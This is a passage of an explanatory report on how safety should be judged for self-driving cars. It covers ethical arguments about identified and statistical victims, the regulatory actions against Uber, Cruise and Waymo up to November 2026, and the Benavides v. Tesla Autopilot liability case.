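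A third problem is that safety equipment can hide bad driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Suppose a company's cars have automatic emergency braking, most older cars do not, and the company's cars have 10% fewer deaths. The braking could account for the whole improvement even if the driving software made the cars more dangerous. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. A fair test would compare the software with a human driving the same car.

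*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists further complications, including standards, regulation and equity. Koopman proposes a set of minimum requirements instead of a single score. A car must do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver, obey traffic laws unless there is a good reason not to, and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. Once a car meets every requirement, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. He is therefore asking for something like parity in several respects, not for cars that are five times as safe as human drivers.

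Strict minimums could lead to many more deaths, however. Suppose a fleet would save 30,000 lives a year but raise deaths among wheelchair users from 100 to 110. Keeping it off the road until engineers fixed the fault would lead to about 2,500 more deaths a month while preventing fewer than one among wheelchair users. Koopman's word "substantive" leaves room for judgment, and a regulator could license the fleet while requiring an urgent fix. The case for strict minimums is much stronger when the harm is large, or when the company could remove it cheaply and hasn't.

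### Do identified people have stronger claims?

These disputes rest on an older philosophical question of whether an identified person has a stronger claim to protection than a statistical one or just gets more attention. In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen called the urge to save an identifiable person from death with little regard to cost the "rule of rescue". Hospitals and rescue services often act on it. Many philosophers think this is a mistake because spending the same money on prevention could save more people, who value their lives just as much.

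The volume edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal contains arguments on both sides. One possible defense is that an identified person faces a large risk, while statistical people each face a small one. The philosopher Johann Frick develops this idea in his chapter on treating and preventing HIV and in a 2015 article, "Contractualism and Social Risk". Contractualism holds that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. It compares individual complaints and doesn't add up small ones to outweigh a large one.

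A lot then depends on whether we judge people's complaints by their prospects beforehand ("ex ante") or by the outcomes afterwards ("ex post"). Frick's main example involves a million children who will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine will save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Ex ante, the second vaccine could well be better for every child, and a loving parent might choose it. Ex post, about 1,000 children will be dead, and each has a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp. Frick thinks the ex ante view is right, partly because people often accept small risks of death for modest benefits.

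Now suppose doctors know which 1,000 children the second vaccine will fail. Those children's prospects are terrible, so on Frick's view they have a decisive complaint against using that vaccine, even though the number of deaths is the same. This view gives identified people a stronger claim without appealing to sympathy or photographs. One awkward consequence is that a genetic test revealing the 1,000 names could turn an acceptable policy into a wrongful one, so officials might prefer not to run the test. Michael Otsuka's chapter in the same volume defends the rival view that a death should not count for less because nobody knew beforehand who would die.

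Frick also limits his argument. A lottery that picked a few people for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects if the experiments led to enough cures. He rejects it because, after the draw, somebody has to kill a particular person who has every reason to object. He holds that a policy must be justifiable at each stage where someone acts, not only at the start. The vaccine passes this test because no doctor ever has to give it to a child they know will die.

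Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, reaches a similar conclusion about prospects with a different argument. In "Should We Wish Well to All?" (2016), he argues that if a treatment is expected to be best for one person, it is fine to give it to her, even with a small risk of death. The same is true for a second person, and a third. A policy for a million people can consist of a million such acts, so it would be strange if the policy were wrong when every act in it was right. The opposing view is that the number of people matters, because a small risk to each of many people makes it nearly certain that somebody will die. Hare replies, in effect, that nobody's treatment gets worse because other people receive it too.

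Replacing one person's car with a self-driving one also changes the risk to pedestrians and other drivers, so the individual acts are not as separate as individual injections. The argument therefore works for self-driving cars only if they also reduce the risk to people outside them.

Hare's chapter in the volume concerns a different puzzle, that there may be no fact about which people a policy would have saved. Traffic is so sensitive to small changes that introducing driverless cars would change which crashes happen and who the victims are. So when a regulator refuses to license a safer fleet, it may not be true of any particular person who dies that they would otherwise have lived. But if that meant the regulator had wronged nobody, officials could let any number of people die as long as chance determined who died. It's more reasonable to conclude that a person can have a legitimate complaint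 about a higher risk even if there is no fact about what would otherwise have happened.

### A person killed by a safer system

Suppose driverless cars cut a woman's annual chance of dying on the road from 12 in 100,000 to 2.4 in 100,000, and cut everyone else's by the same proportion, but one of the cars then kills her. The strongest defense of licensing the cars is that it was the best available decision for her, given everything known at the time. She had as much reason to want the cars as the people who survived did. On Frick's and Hare's views, the regulator did not wrong her.

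Looking at outcomes instead of prospects doesn't give a reason to ban the machines either. Her family could object that prospects are no use to the dead, and that she lost everything while most other people gained only a slightly lower risk. This ex post objection is powerful in the vaccine example because the alternative there is only a limp. But without the machines, more people would have died on the road, and each would have lost as much as she did.

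The family might add that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death, and that the company killed her while a regulator who kept the cars off the road would only have let others die. This carries some weight, particularly for a pedestrian who never agreed to take part. But human drivers kill pedestrians too, and she never agreed to that risk either. The usual reason not to harm one person for the sake of others is that nobody should be sacrificed for someone else's benefit, and that reason applies less clearly to a policy that also made her safer.

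Her family has a better complaint about the particular fault that killed her. If she used a wheelchair, and the company knew that its software often failed to recognize wheelchairs, then it had reason to know that her risk was much higher than average. Frick's test would then count against continuing to run the cars unchanged, even though it supported releasing them. The company cannot defend itself by saying that a human driver would have been worse on average, because it could have run the same fleet with the fault fixed and has to justify not doing so.

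Self-driving cars reduce everyone's risk only if they are safer than careful drivers, not just the average driver. In Goodall's crash data, Americans driving with a child in the rear seat are already about 3 times as safe as the average driver. Such a family would double its crash risk by switching to a car 1.5 times as safe as the average driver, even though the national average would improve. The threshold for deaths could be different. But Frick's and Hare's arguments depend on improving each person's prospects, so they support a fleet 4 or 5 times as safe as the average driver much more strongly than one at parity.

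## What has suspended or ended driverless car services?

The three best-known suspensions in the United States involved progressively less harm. Arizona suspended Uber in 2018 after a test car killed a woman, and California suspended Cruise in 2023 after a taxi dragged an injured woman along a street. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after its taxis repeatedly drove into closed lanes without hurting anybody. Officials seem to have cared less about the number of victims than about what the cars did wrong, whether the company was honest about it, and whether earlier fixes had worked.

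### Uber, 2018

Uber's test cars had a poor record before their first fatal crash. They had covered roughly 3 million miles, and their backup drivers often had to take over. The New York Times reported that in Arizona the company was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles between interventions. Five days before the crash, a manager warned executives by email that cars were getting damaged almost every other day.

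On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, and relied on the backup driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

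Uber cooperated with the investigation, and police released video of the crash within days. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had welcomed the company to the state, suspended its testing eight days after the crash. Uber stopped its tests everywhere, settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona operation in May 2018. It returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December but sold its loss-making self-driving unit two years later. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

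Ordinary American drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths over 3 million miles, so a death that early was a bad sign about Uber's cars in particular. Arizona stayed open to other companies, and Waymo opened its paid taxi service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, less than nine months after the death.

### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, reported 65% fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles, a safety multiple of nearly 3. San Francisco's fire and transport officials still opposed its expansion because its cars kept getting in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023 the state let Cruise charge for rides at all hours. A week later one of its taxis collided with a fire truck, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the company to halve its fleet.

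On October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing Fifth Street, just past Market Street, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with serious injuries. Officials never published her name.

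Cruise gave journalists an account that left out the dragging. The DMV said Cruise staff had shown the agency video only up to the car's first stop, while Cruise said they had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to review the incident found that staff had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not told officials what it showed. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

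On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its service nationwide two days later. It also recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. A California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the cost of expanding in a competitive market.

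The crash alone probably didn't end Cruise, since a richer or more patient owner might have continued. But general hostility to driverless cars doesn't easily explain the suspension, because Waymo faced the same regulators and many of the same opponents in the same city and kept its permits.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has much stronger evidence of safety than either company had. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that it had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. These reductions equal safety multiples of about 5.6, 20 and 14.

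Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with its baseline from police records. Outsiders can check many of the crashes in NHTSA's reports, but not the mileage. The insurance study that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims is a useful second check because it used claims instead of police records. But it wasn't fully independent, because Waymo employees wrote it with staff of the insurer Swiss Re.

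The multiple of 20 depends on very few crashes. Waymo's estimate that its fleet prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days, at 4 million miles a week, implies that human drivers would have about 0.23 such crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have

270 × 0.23 ≈ 62.

If Waymo's count was 95% lower than that expected of human drivers, it was about three. Chance can easily produce a count of three when the true average is one or eight. The usual 95% range for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which would make Waymo's taxis between 7 and 100 times as safe as human drivers. They are almost certainly safer on this measure, but nobody can say with confidence that they are 20 times as safe.

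The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars by the end of 2025. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Neither death appears to have been the taxi's fault. But a test that counts both deaths would need about 580 million miles to show parity with human drivers at 95% confidence, and one that counts only at-fault deaths would need about 550 million miles without an at-fault death. Waymo has driven roughly half of either distance.

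Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised the same objection as Koopman about constant software changes, and told Sataua that driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to spread. The record is also a weak defense of freeway driving, because Waymo's human baseline leaves out freeways and its headline percentages therefore can't show how well its cars compare with human drivers there.

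### The cat, the school buses and the child

Before November 2026, Waymo survived several widely publicized failures. The first was the death of KitKat, the San Francisco cat, on October 27, 2025. The company acknowledged that its taxi had run over him and said that he had darted underneath as it pulled away. City politicians responded with the resolution on local control. The state did not restrict the company. On November 21, the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

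The school-bus violations were more serious, though nobody was hurt. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admitted that its cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off again too early. St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

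Waymo said it had finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025. Most reported incidents came after that date, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot accidents. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. The cars kept operating throughout, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, so a later change may have solved the problem.

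The Santa Monica crash in January 2026 injured a child outside a school. It led to two federal investigations, but California continued to approve Waymo's growth. According to the letter approving its next expansion (CPUC, 2026), Waymo applied to the state's Public Utilities Commission on January 28, five days after the crash and the same day NHTSA opened its investigation. The commission approved the expansion on August 14. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the approval widened the service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and let Waymo enter Sacramento and San Diego.

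Officials allowed Waymo to grow after the girl's injury, though they may have privately taken the crash into account and asked for changes. If sympathy for an identified victim decided such cases, her injury should have damaged the company more than anything that happened on the freeways.

### November 2026

Waymo started offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. In the report for its first freeway recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company described six occasions in April 2026 when its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the fleet handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said that the software had either failed to recognize the zones or given too much weight to avoiding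 other hazards. According to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), one car carried a San Francisco couple through a construction zone at speed with police in pursuit.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. The update was supposed to make the cars recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to give more help to cars that entered one. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* that freeway driving resumed on June 25 and public rides started to return in late July.

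| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix |
| After April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving and changes its procedures |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo installs another update |
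| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls |

The DMV cited two of the November incidents. On November 5, three taxis entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day a taxi on Interstate 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A driver's video of the incident spread widely online.

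Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated". Its later recall filing disclosed more than the DMV had, listing eleven incidents since the start of October, none of which had caused a collision or injury. Waymo deserves only modest credit for candor because the law required the filing, but nobody has accused it of hiding footage as Cruise did.

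The state's order took effect on November 11 and became public on the 17th. In it, the state called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and stressed that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then also withdrew from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. It continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets in 15 metropolitan areas.

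The two recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned hand signals from police and followed a collision at an intersection where something had briefly blocked a taxi's view of an officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already updated the software for hand signals. On November 30 it still had no fix for the closed lanes except keeping the cars off freeways, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Before the cars can return, Waymo must convince the DMV that they can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for their return, so the ban was still in force going into December.

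Eleven incidents without a collision or injury are weak evidence that the ban was an overreaction. If each incident had an independent chance p of a collision, the chance of no collisions in eleven would be (1 − p)¹¹. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 24%, so the record can't rule out a collision rate of nearly one in four incidents. The evidence is even weaker because some of the cars entered the same closure together, so those incidents weren't independent. The people at risk were construction workers on foot beside fast traffic, and the next incident could have killed several of them.

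The ban may have replaced a safer driver with a more dangerous one. Human drivers also crash into work zones, and about 900 people a year die in such crashes in the United States. Officials did not publish a comparison of how often people and Waymo's cars enter closed lanes per freeway mile. Some passengers probably took a human-driven car instead, and others a longer Waymo ride on city streets.

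However, the DMV's case does not depend on that comparison. Waymo had changed its procedures in April and its software in June and on November 6, and cars entered closed lanes again after each change. After three failed fixes, the DMV had good reason to doubt the fourth. Removing the cars from freeways also targeted the fault while leaving most of the service running, so the state gave up much less of the safety benefit than it would have by suspending all of Waymo's permits.

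In Phoenix on November 16, an SUV that police think may have been speeding struck a Waymo stopped at an intersection and pushed it into a second Waymo. Three people went to the hospital, and local television reported that the SUV's driver was in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. The crash did far more harm than all of the freeway incidents combined, but it revealed little about how dangerous Waymo's driving is, and the register lists no regulatory action over it.

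### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service shows that a weak safety record does not always lead to a suspension. The service began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat who could stop the car. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA. Outside analysts estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by then, or about 57,000 miles per crash. Fortune reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis were doing four to eight times worse than human drivers.

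That comparison is rough because companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers wouldn't mention to the police, and because the employee may have prevented other crashes. The comparison is also hard to check, because Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information. Waymo publishes far more about its crashes.

No authority had suspended Tesla's Austin service by early 2026. The fleet was small, and none of the reported crashes had killed anybody. Texas also did not then require the kind of permit that California can suspend. In California, Tesla's ride service used human drivers, and the State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. The difference in treatment therefore probably owes more to where each company operates, and what powers officials have there, than to which is safer. (The lawsuits over Autopilot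 concern cars that customers drive themselves.)

### Riders and polls

Waymo's ridership grew from about 250,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2025 to more than half a million by November 2026, despite the incidents involving the cat, the school buses and the girl in Santa Monica, and the first freeway recall. This growth is only weak evidence that riders don't care about failures, because Waymo was adding cars and cities the whole time. Demand could have fallen among existing customers while the total rose. It is also too early to know whether the loss of freeway service, which makes many trips slower, will reduce bookings.

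Pew's figure of 71% uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car suggests that national opinion is much less favorable. In San Francisco, where the cars are a familiar sight, support for driverless taxis rose from 44% of voters in 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to GrowSF, a local political group with many supporters in the technology industry. The Pew and GrowSF questions differ, since someone can support a service they would never use, and San Franciscans may have been unusually open to the technology from the start. But the rise within the city is harder to explain by either of these differences. It fits the idea that people become less alarmed as a technology gets familiar, and it may also reflect the departure of Cruise.

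Organized opposition has been more effective at keeping services out than at removing them. In Boston, where Waymo had no taxi service, councilors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every car, with support from the Teamsters union. Opponents in San Francisco had the harder task of persuading a state agency to take away a service that many residents were already using. The city's objections had failed to stop either Cruise or Waymo from expanding in August 2023.

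### What predicts a shutdown?

| Case | Who was harmed | Failure repeated after a fix | Dispute over disclosure | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | One woman killed | No | No | Arizona suspended testing |
| Cruise, 2023 | One woman seriously injured | No | Yes | California suspended driverless permits |
| Waymo, cat, 2025 | A cat killed | No | No | None from the state |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | Nobody | Yes | No | Recall and federal review |
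| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | One girl slightly injured | No | No | Two federal investigations |
| Waymo, freeways, November 2026 | Nobody | Yes | No | California barred freeway driving |

Having an identifiable victim is a poor predictor of whether a driverless car service is suspended or ended. The most restrictive action against Waymo came when there was no victim, and the two victims who got the most public sympathy, a named cat and a child shown on video, led to no suspension. Identified victims may still have an indirect effect by drawing reporters and investigators to a company that is failing in other ways.

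Candor matters most in the Cruise case. The DMV gave misrepresentation as one of its grounds for the suspension, and a regulator that can't trust a company's account can't judge its proposed fixes. But Uber and Waymo both had suspensions without concealing anything.

Repeated failures after a claimed fix explain the freeway ban well, but they don't explain why the school-bus violations led only to a review. The reason may be that a different kind of regulator was involved. The bus incidents happened in Texas and Georgia, and NHTSA responded. It usually works through investigations and recalls, whereas California's DMV can change a permit within days. The DMV has also been using smaller penalties more often. Under rules announced in April 2026, a fleet that fails to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official request can face permit restrictions as well as suspension, according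 to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

All three suspensions also followed behavior that a careful driver would normally avoid: ignoring a pedestrian in the road for five seconds, driving on with someone trapped under the car, and steering between cones into a construction site. This pattern fits Slovic's account of accidents as signals better than it fits a count of injuries. Such behavior may be the best single predictor of a suspension, though the school bus cases are again an exception.

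Six cases are too few to establish what causes a driverless car service to be suspended or ended. Five possible causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so many explanations would fit the table equally well. The same agency made two of the three decisions to suspend, and its experience with Cruise may have made it quicker to act against Waymo. The table also draws on cases that became famous, so it mostly omits failures that officials noticed and quietly let pass, which would be the best evidence of what the public will tolerate.

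Nobody knows how regulators and riders would respond if a company that had told the truth about its failures, and whose fleet had a long record of being several times safer than human drivers, clearly caused a death. This case matters most for the future, but it has not happened yet. Uber's car killed someone before the company had shown that its system was safe, and Waymo does not appear to have caused a death.

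## How do lawsuits treat a product that harms some people and saves more?

American product liability cases depend on whether a product wrongly injured a particular person, and saving other people is not a defense. A manufacturer can prove that its product prevents far more deaths than it causes and still lose if a jury finds that a reasonable design change would have prevented the plaintiff's injury. Lives saved matter mainly when jurors compare designs or decide whether the company should pay punitive damages as well as compensation.

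Benavides v. Tesla, which a Miami jury decided in August 2025, shows each stage of such a case. It is only a partial guide to lawsuits over driverless taxis, because it concerned Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to watch the road.

### The crash in Key Largo

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane rural road with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control would not go above 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. It ran through a T-junction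 and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

McGee blamed himself at the scene. He later agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. But he testified that he had expected a Tesla on Autopilot to stop for a parked car. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for not paying attention. He often restarted it by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on other roads.

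### From complaint to trial

Benavides's estate sued Tesla in April 2021, Angulo sued in 2022, and the court joined the two cases. They claimed that the car had a defective design, a manufacturing defect and inadequate warnings, and that Tesla had misrepresented what the car could do. Both plaintiffs settled separately with McGee.

In the next stage, disclosure (discovery in the United States), each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This is often when the public learns what a company knew. In this case, the records showed that Tesla had logged McGee's misuse of Autopilot but had not significantly restricted his access to it.

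Disclosure can cause a separate dispute. The plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla had covered up crash data. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) replied that the judge, Beth Bloom, had already found no bad faith, and that the accusation had prejudiced the jurors. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had said did not exist. If both accounts are accurate, she took a harsher view of Tesla's conduct after the verdict.

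Before trial, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss any claim that no reasonable jury could accept. Judge Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims but let the design and warning claims continue, according to Fortune (2025). She also let the plaintiffs ask for punitive damages, because a jury could find that Tesla had "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and make money.

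Many cases end for lack of evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a suit over a Tesla crash that failed because the plaintiff had no expert witness, no evidence about the design of the car's touchscreen and no evidence that a safer alternative was feasible. Experts are expensive, so a person with a minor injury may have a good claim that isn't worth bringing.

### When is a design defective?

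The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, summarizes Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Under both tests, jurors must consider what was technically possible when the company made the product.

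The consumer expectations test can be hard to apply to complicated machines, because consumers may have no clear expectations about them. In the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a two-year-old climbed into his mother's new Tesla and started it, and the car hit her. She relied only on this test and lost. According to Notice Registry's summary of the ruling, ordinary consumers could not form minimum safety expectations about such an unusual event in such a complex car. AI systems will probably raise the same problem. Plaintiffs would then be more likely to use the risk-utility test, which requires expert evidence.

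The risk-utility test compares a product with a better version of itself, not with what people used before. In the earlier example, driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 8,000. Suppose the country has 200 million cars, and a software change costing $10 per car each year would cut deaths to 7,500. The change would cost $2 billion a year and save 500 lives. If each life is worth $10 million, the benefit is $5 billion, so leaving the change out looks unreasonable. The families of those 500 people would have a strong case against the manufacturer, even though its cars had helped cut road deaths by 80%. If the change cost $50 per car, or $10 billion a year, their case would be much weaker.

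The plaintiffs in Benavides proposed three changes: software that stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Tesla answered that no car in 2019 had all three. That was a fair point about the braking, but General Motors' Super Cruise, sold since 2017, had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways. The Chamber also argued that braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop for imaginary hazards and get hit from behind. The risk-utility test allows a manufacturer to raise this kind of safety trade-off.

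Tesla also argued that none of the changes would have prevented the crash, because McGee was speeding and not looking. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign. But the jury had to decide what probably happened in one crash, and Autopilot's record on other roads was little help in deciding that.

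| Question for the court | Do lives saved elsewhere matter? |
|---|---|
| Was the product as safe as consumers expect? | Very little |
| Should the company have used another design? | Yes, if the change would have made the product more dangerous or less useful for others |
| Did the defect cause this injury? | No |
| How much compensation is due? | No |
| Does the company deserve punishment? | Yes, as evidence that it was trying to improve safety |

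### The verdict

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the full compensation as $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million altogether. Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of nearly $243 million. Before the trial, Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

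It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. Marquette's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that an earlier jury cleared Tesla in the death of a driver who had been drinking.

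The driver took 67% of the blame for this crash, but a driverless taxi has no driver to share it. If a jury held the taxi's maker fully responsible for the same injuries, compensation alone would be $129 million, three times the compensation Tesla owes for this crash. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, people similarly blamed a machine more when it was driving alone.

### The appeal

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. An appeals court looks for legal mistakes without hearing the witnesses again, and it can overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award.

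On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to rule for the company or order a new trial or, failing that, to remove or reduce the punitive damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society. The Chamber and other business groups filed their brief the same day. A free-market legal group also filed one that day, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026).

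Part of the dispute is over how to calculate the limit on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which allows up to $127.71 million. They also argue that when compensation is large, the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount as the compensation. The table shows what Tesla would pay in each case, excluding interest.

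| Result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 |

Tesla's best argument against any punitive damages may be Tesla v. Banner, a Florida case over another fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. A trial judge found "reasonable evidence" that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, knew Autopilot was defective, according to InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*. In 2025 a state appeals court rejected the claim for punitive damages anyway, because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts normally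 follow state appeals courts' rulings on state law. But Banner concerned punitive damages, so the compensation in Benavides could survive even if the Eleventh Circuit followed Banner.

States don't always oppose large awards. *Ga. Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm $100M Fatal Crash Award* (Caulder, 2023) reports that Georgia asked the same court to uphold $100 million in punitive damages against a maker of seat belts for Mazda cars. Georgia's law on punitive damages differs from Florida's, so the two positions can be consistent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the Tesla appeal as pending in August 2026.

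### Settlements

Trials like this one are rare. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) notes that Tesla often settles claims over its driver-assistance systems out of court. In September 2026 the company settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway. The terms are confidential, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

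A settlement pays the family sooner and spares them the risk of losing. It also keeps the amount secret and can keep internal documents out of open court, so the public sees only a few unrepresentative cases. $243 million is therefore not a reliable estimate of the usual payout for a death involving Autopilot.

The Mendoza case also shows how safety claims can hurt a company. Musk had said a car with Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver, and the judge ruled that the family could sue over such statements. Advertising how much safer a product is than human drivers may win some customers, but it also raises what consumers can reasonably expect from the product. Publishing crash rates with their limitations is probably legally safer than making a general promise.

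### How jurors react to trade-offs

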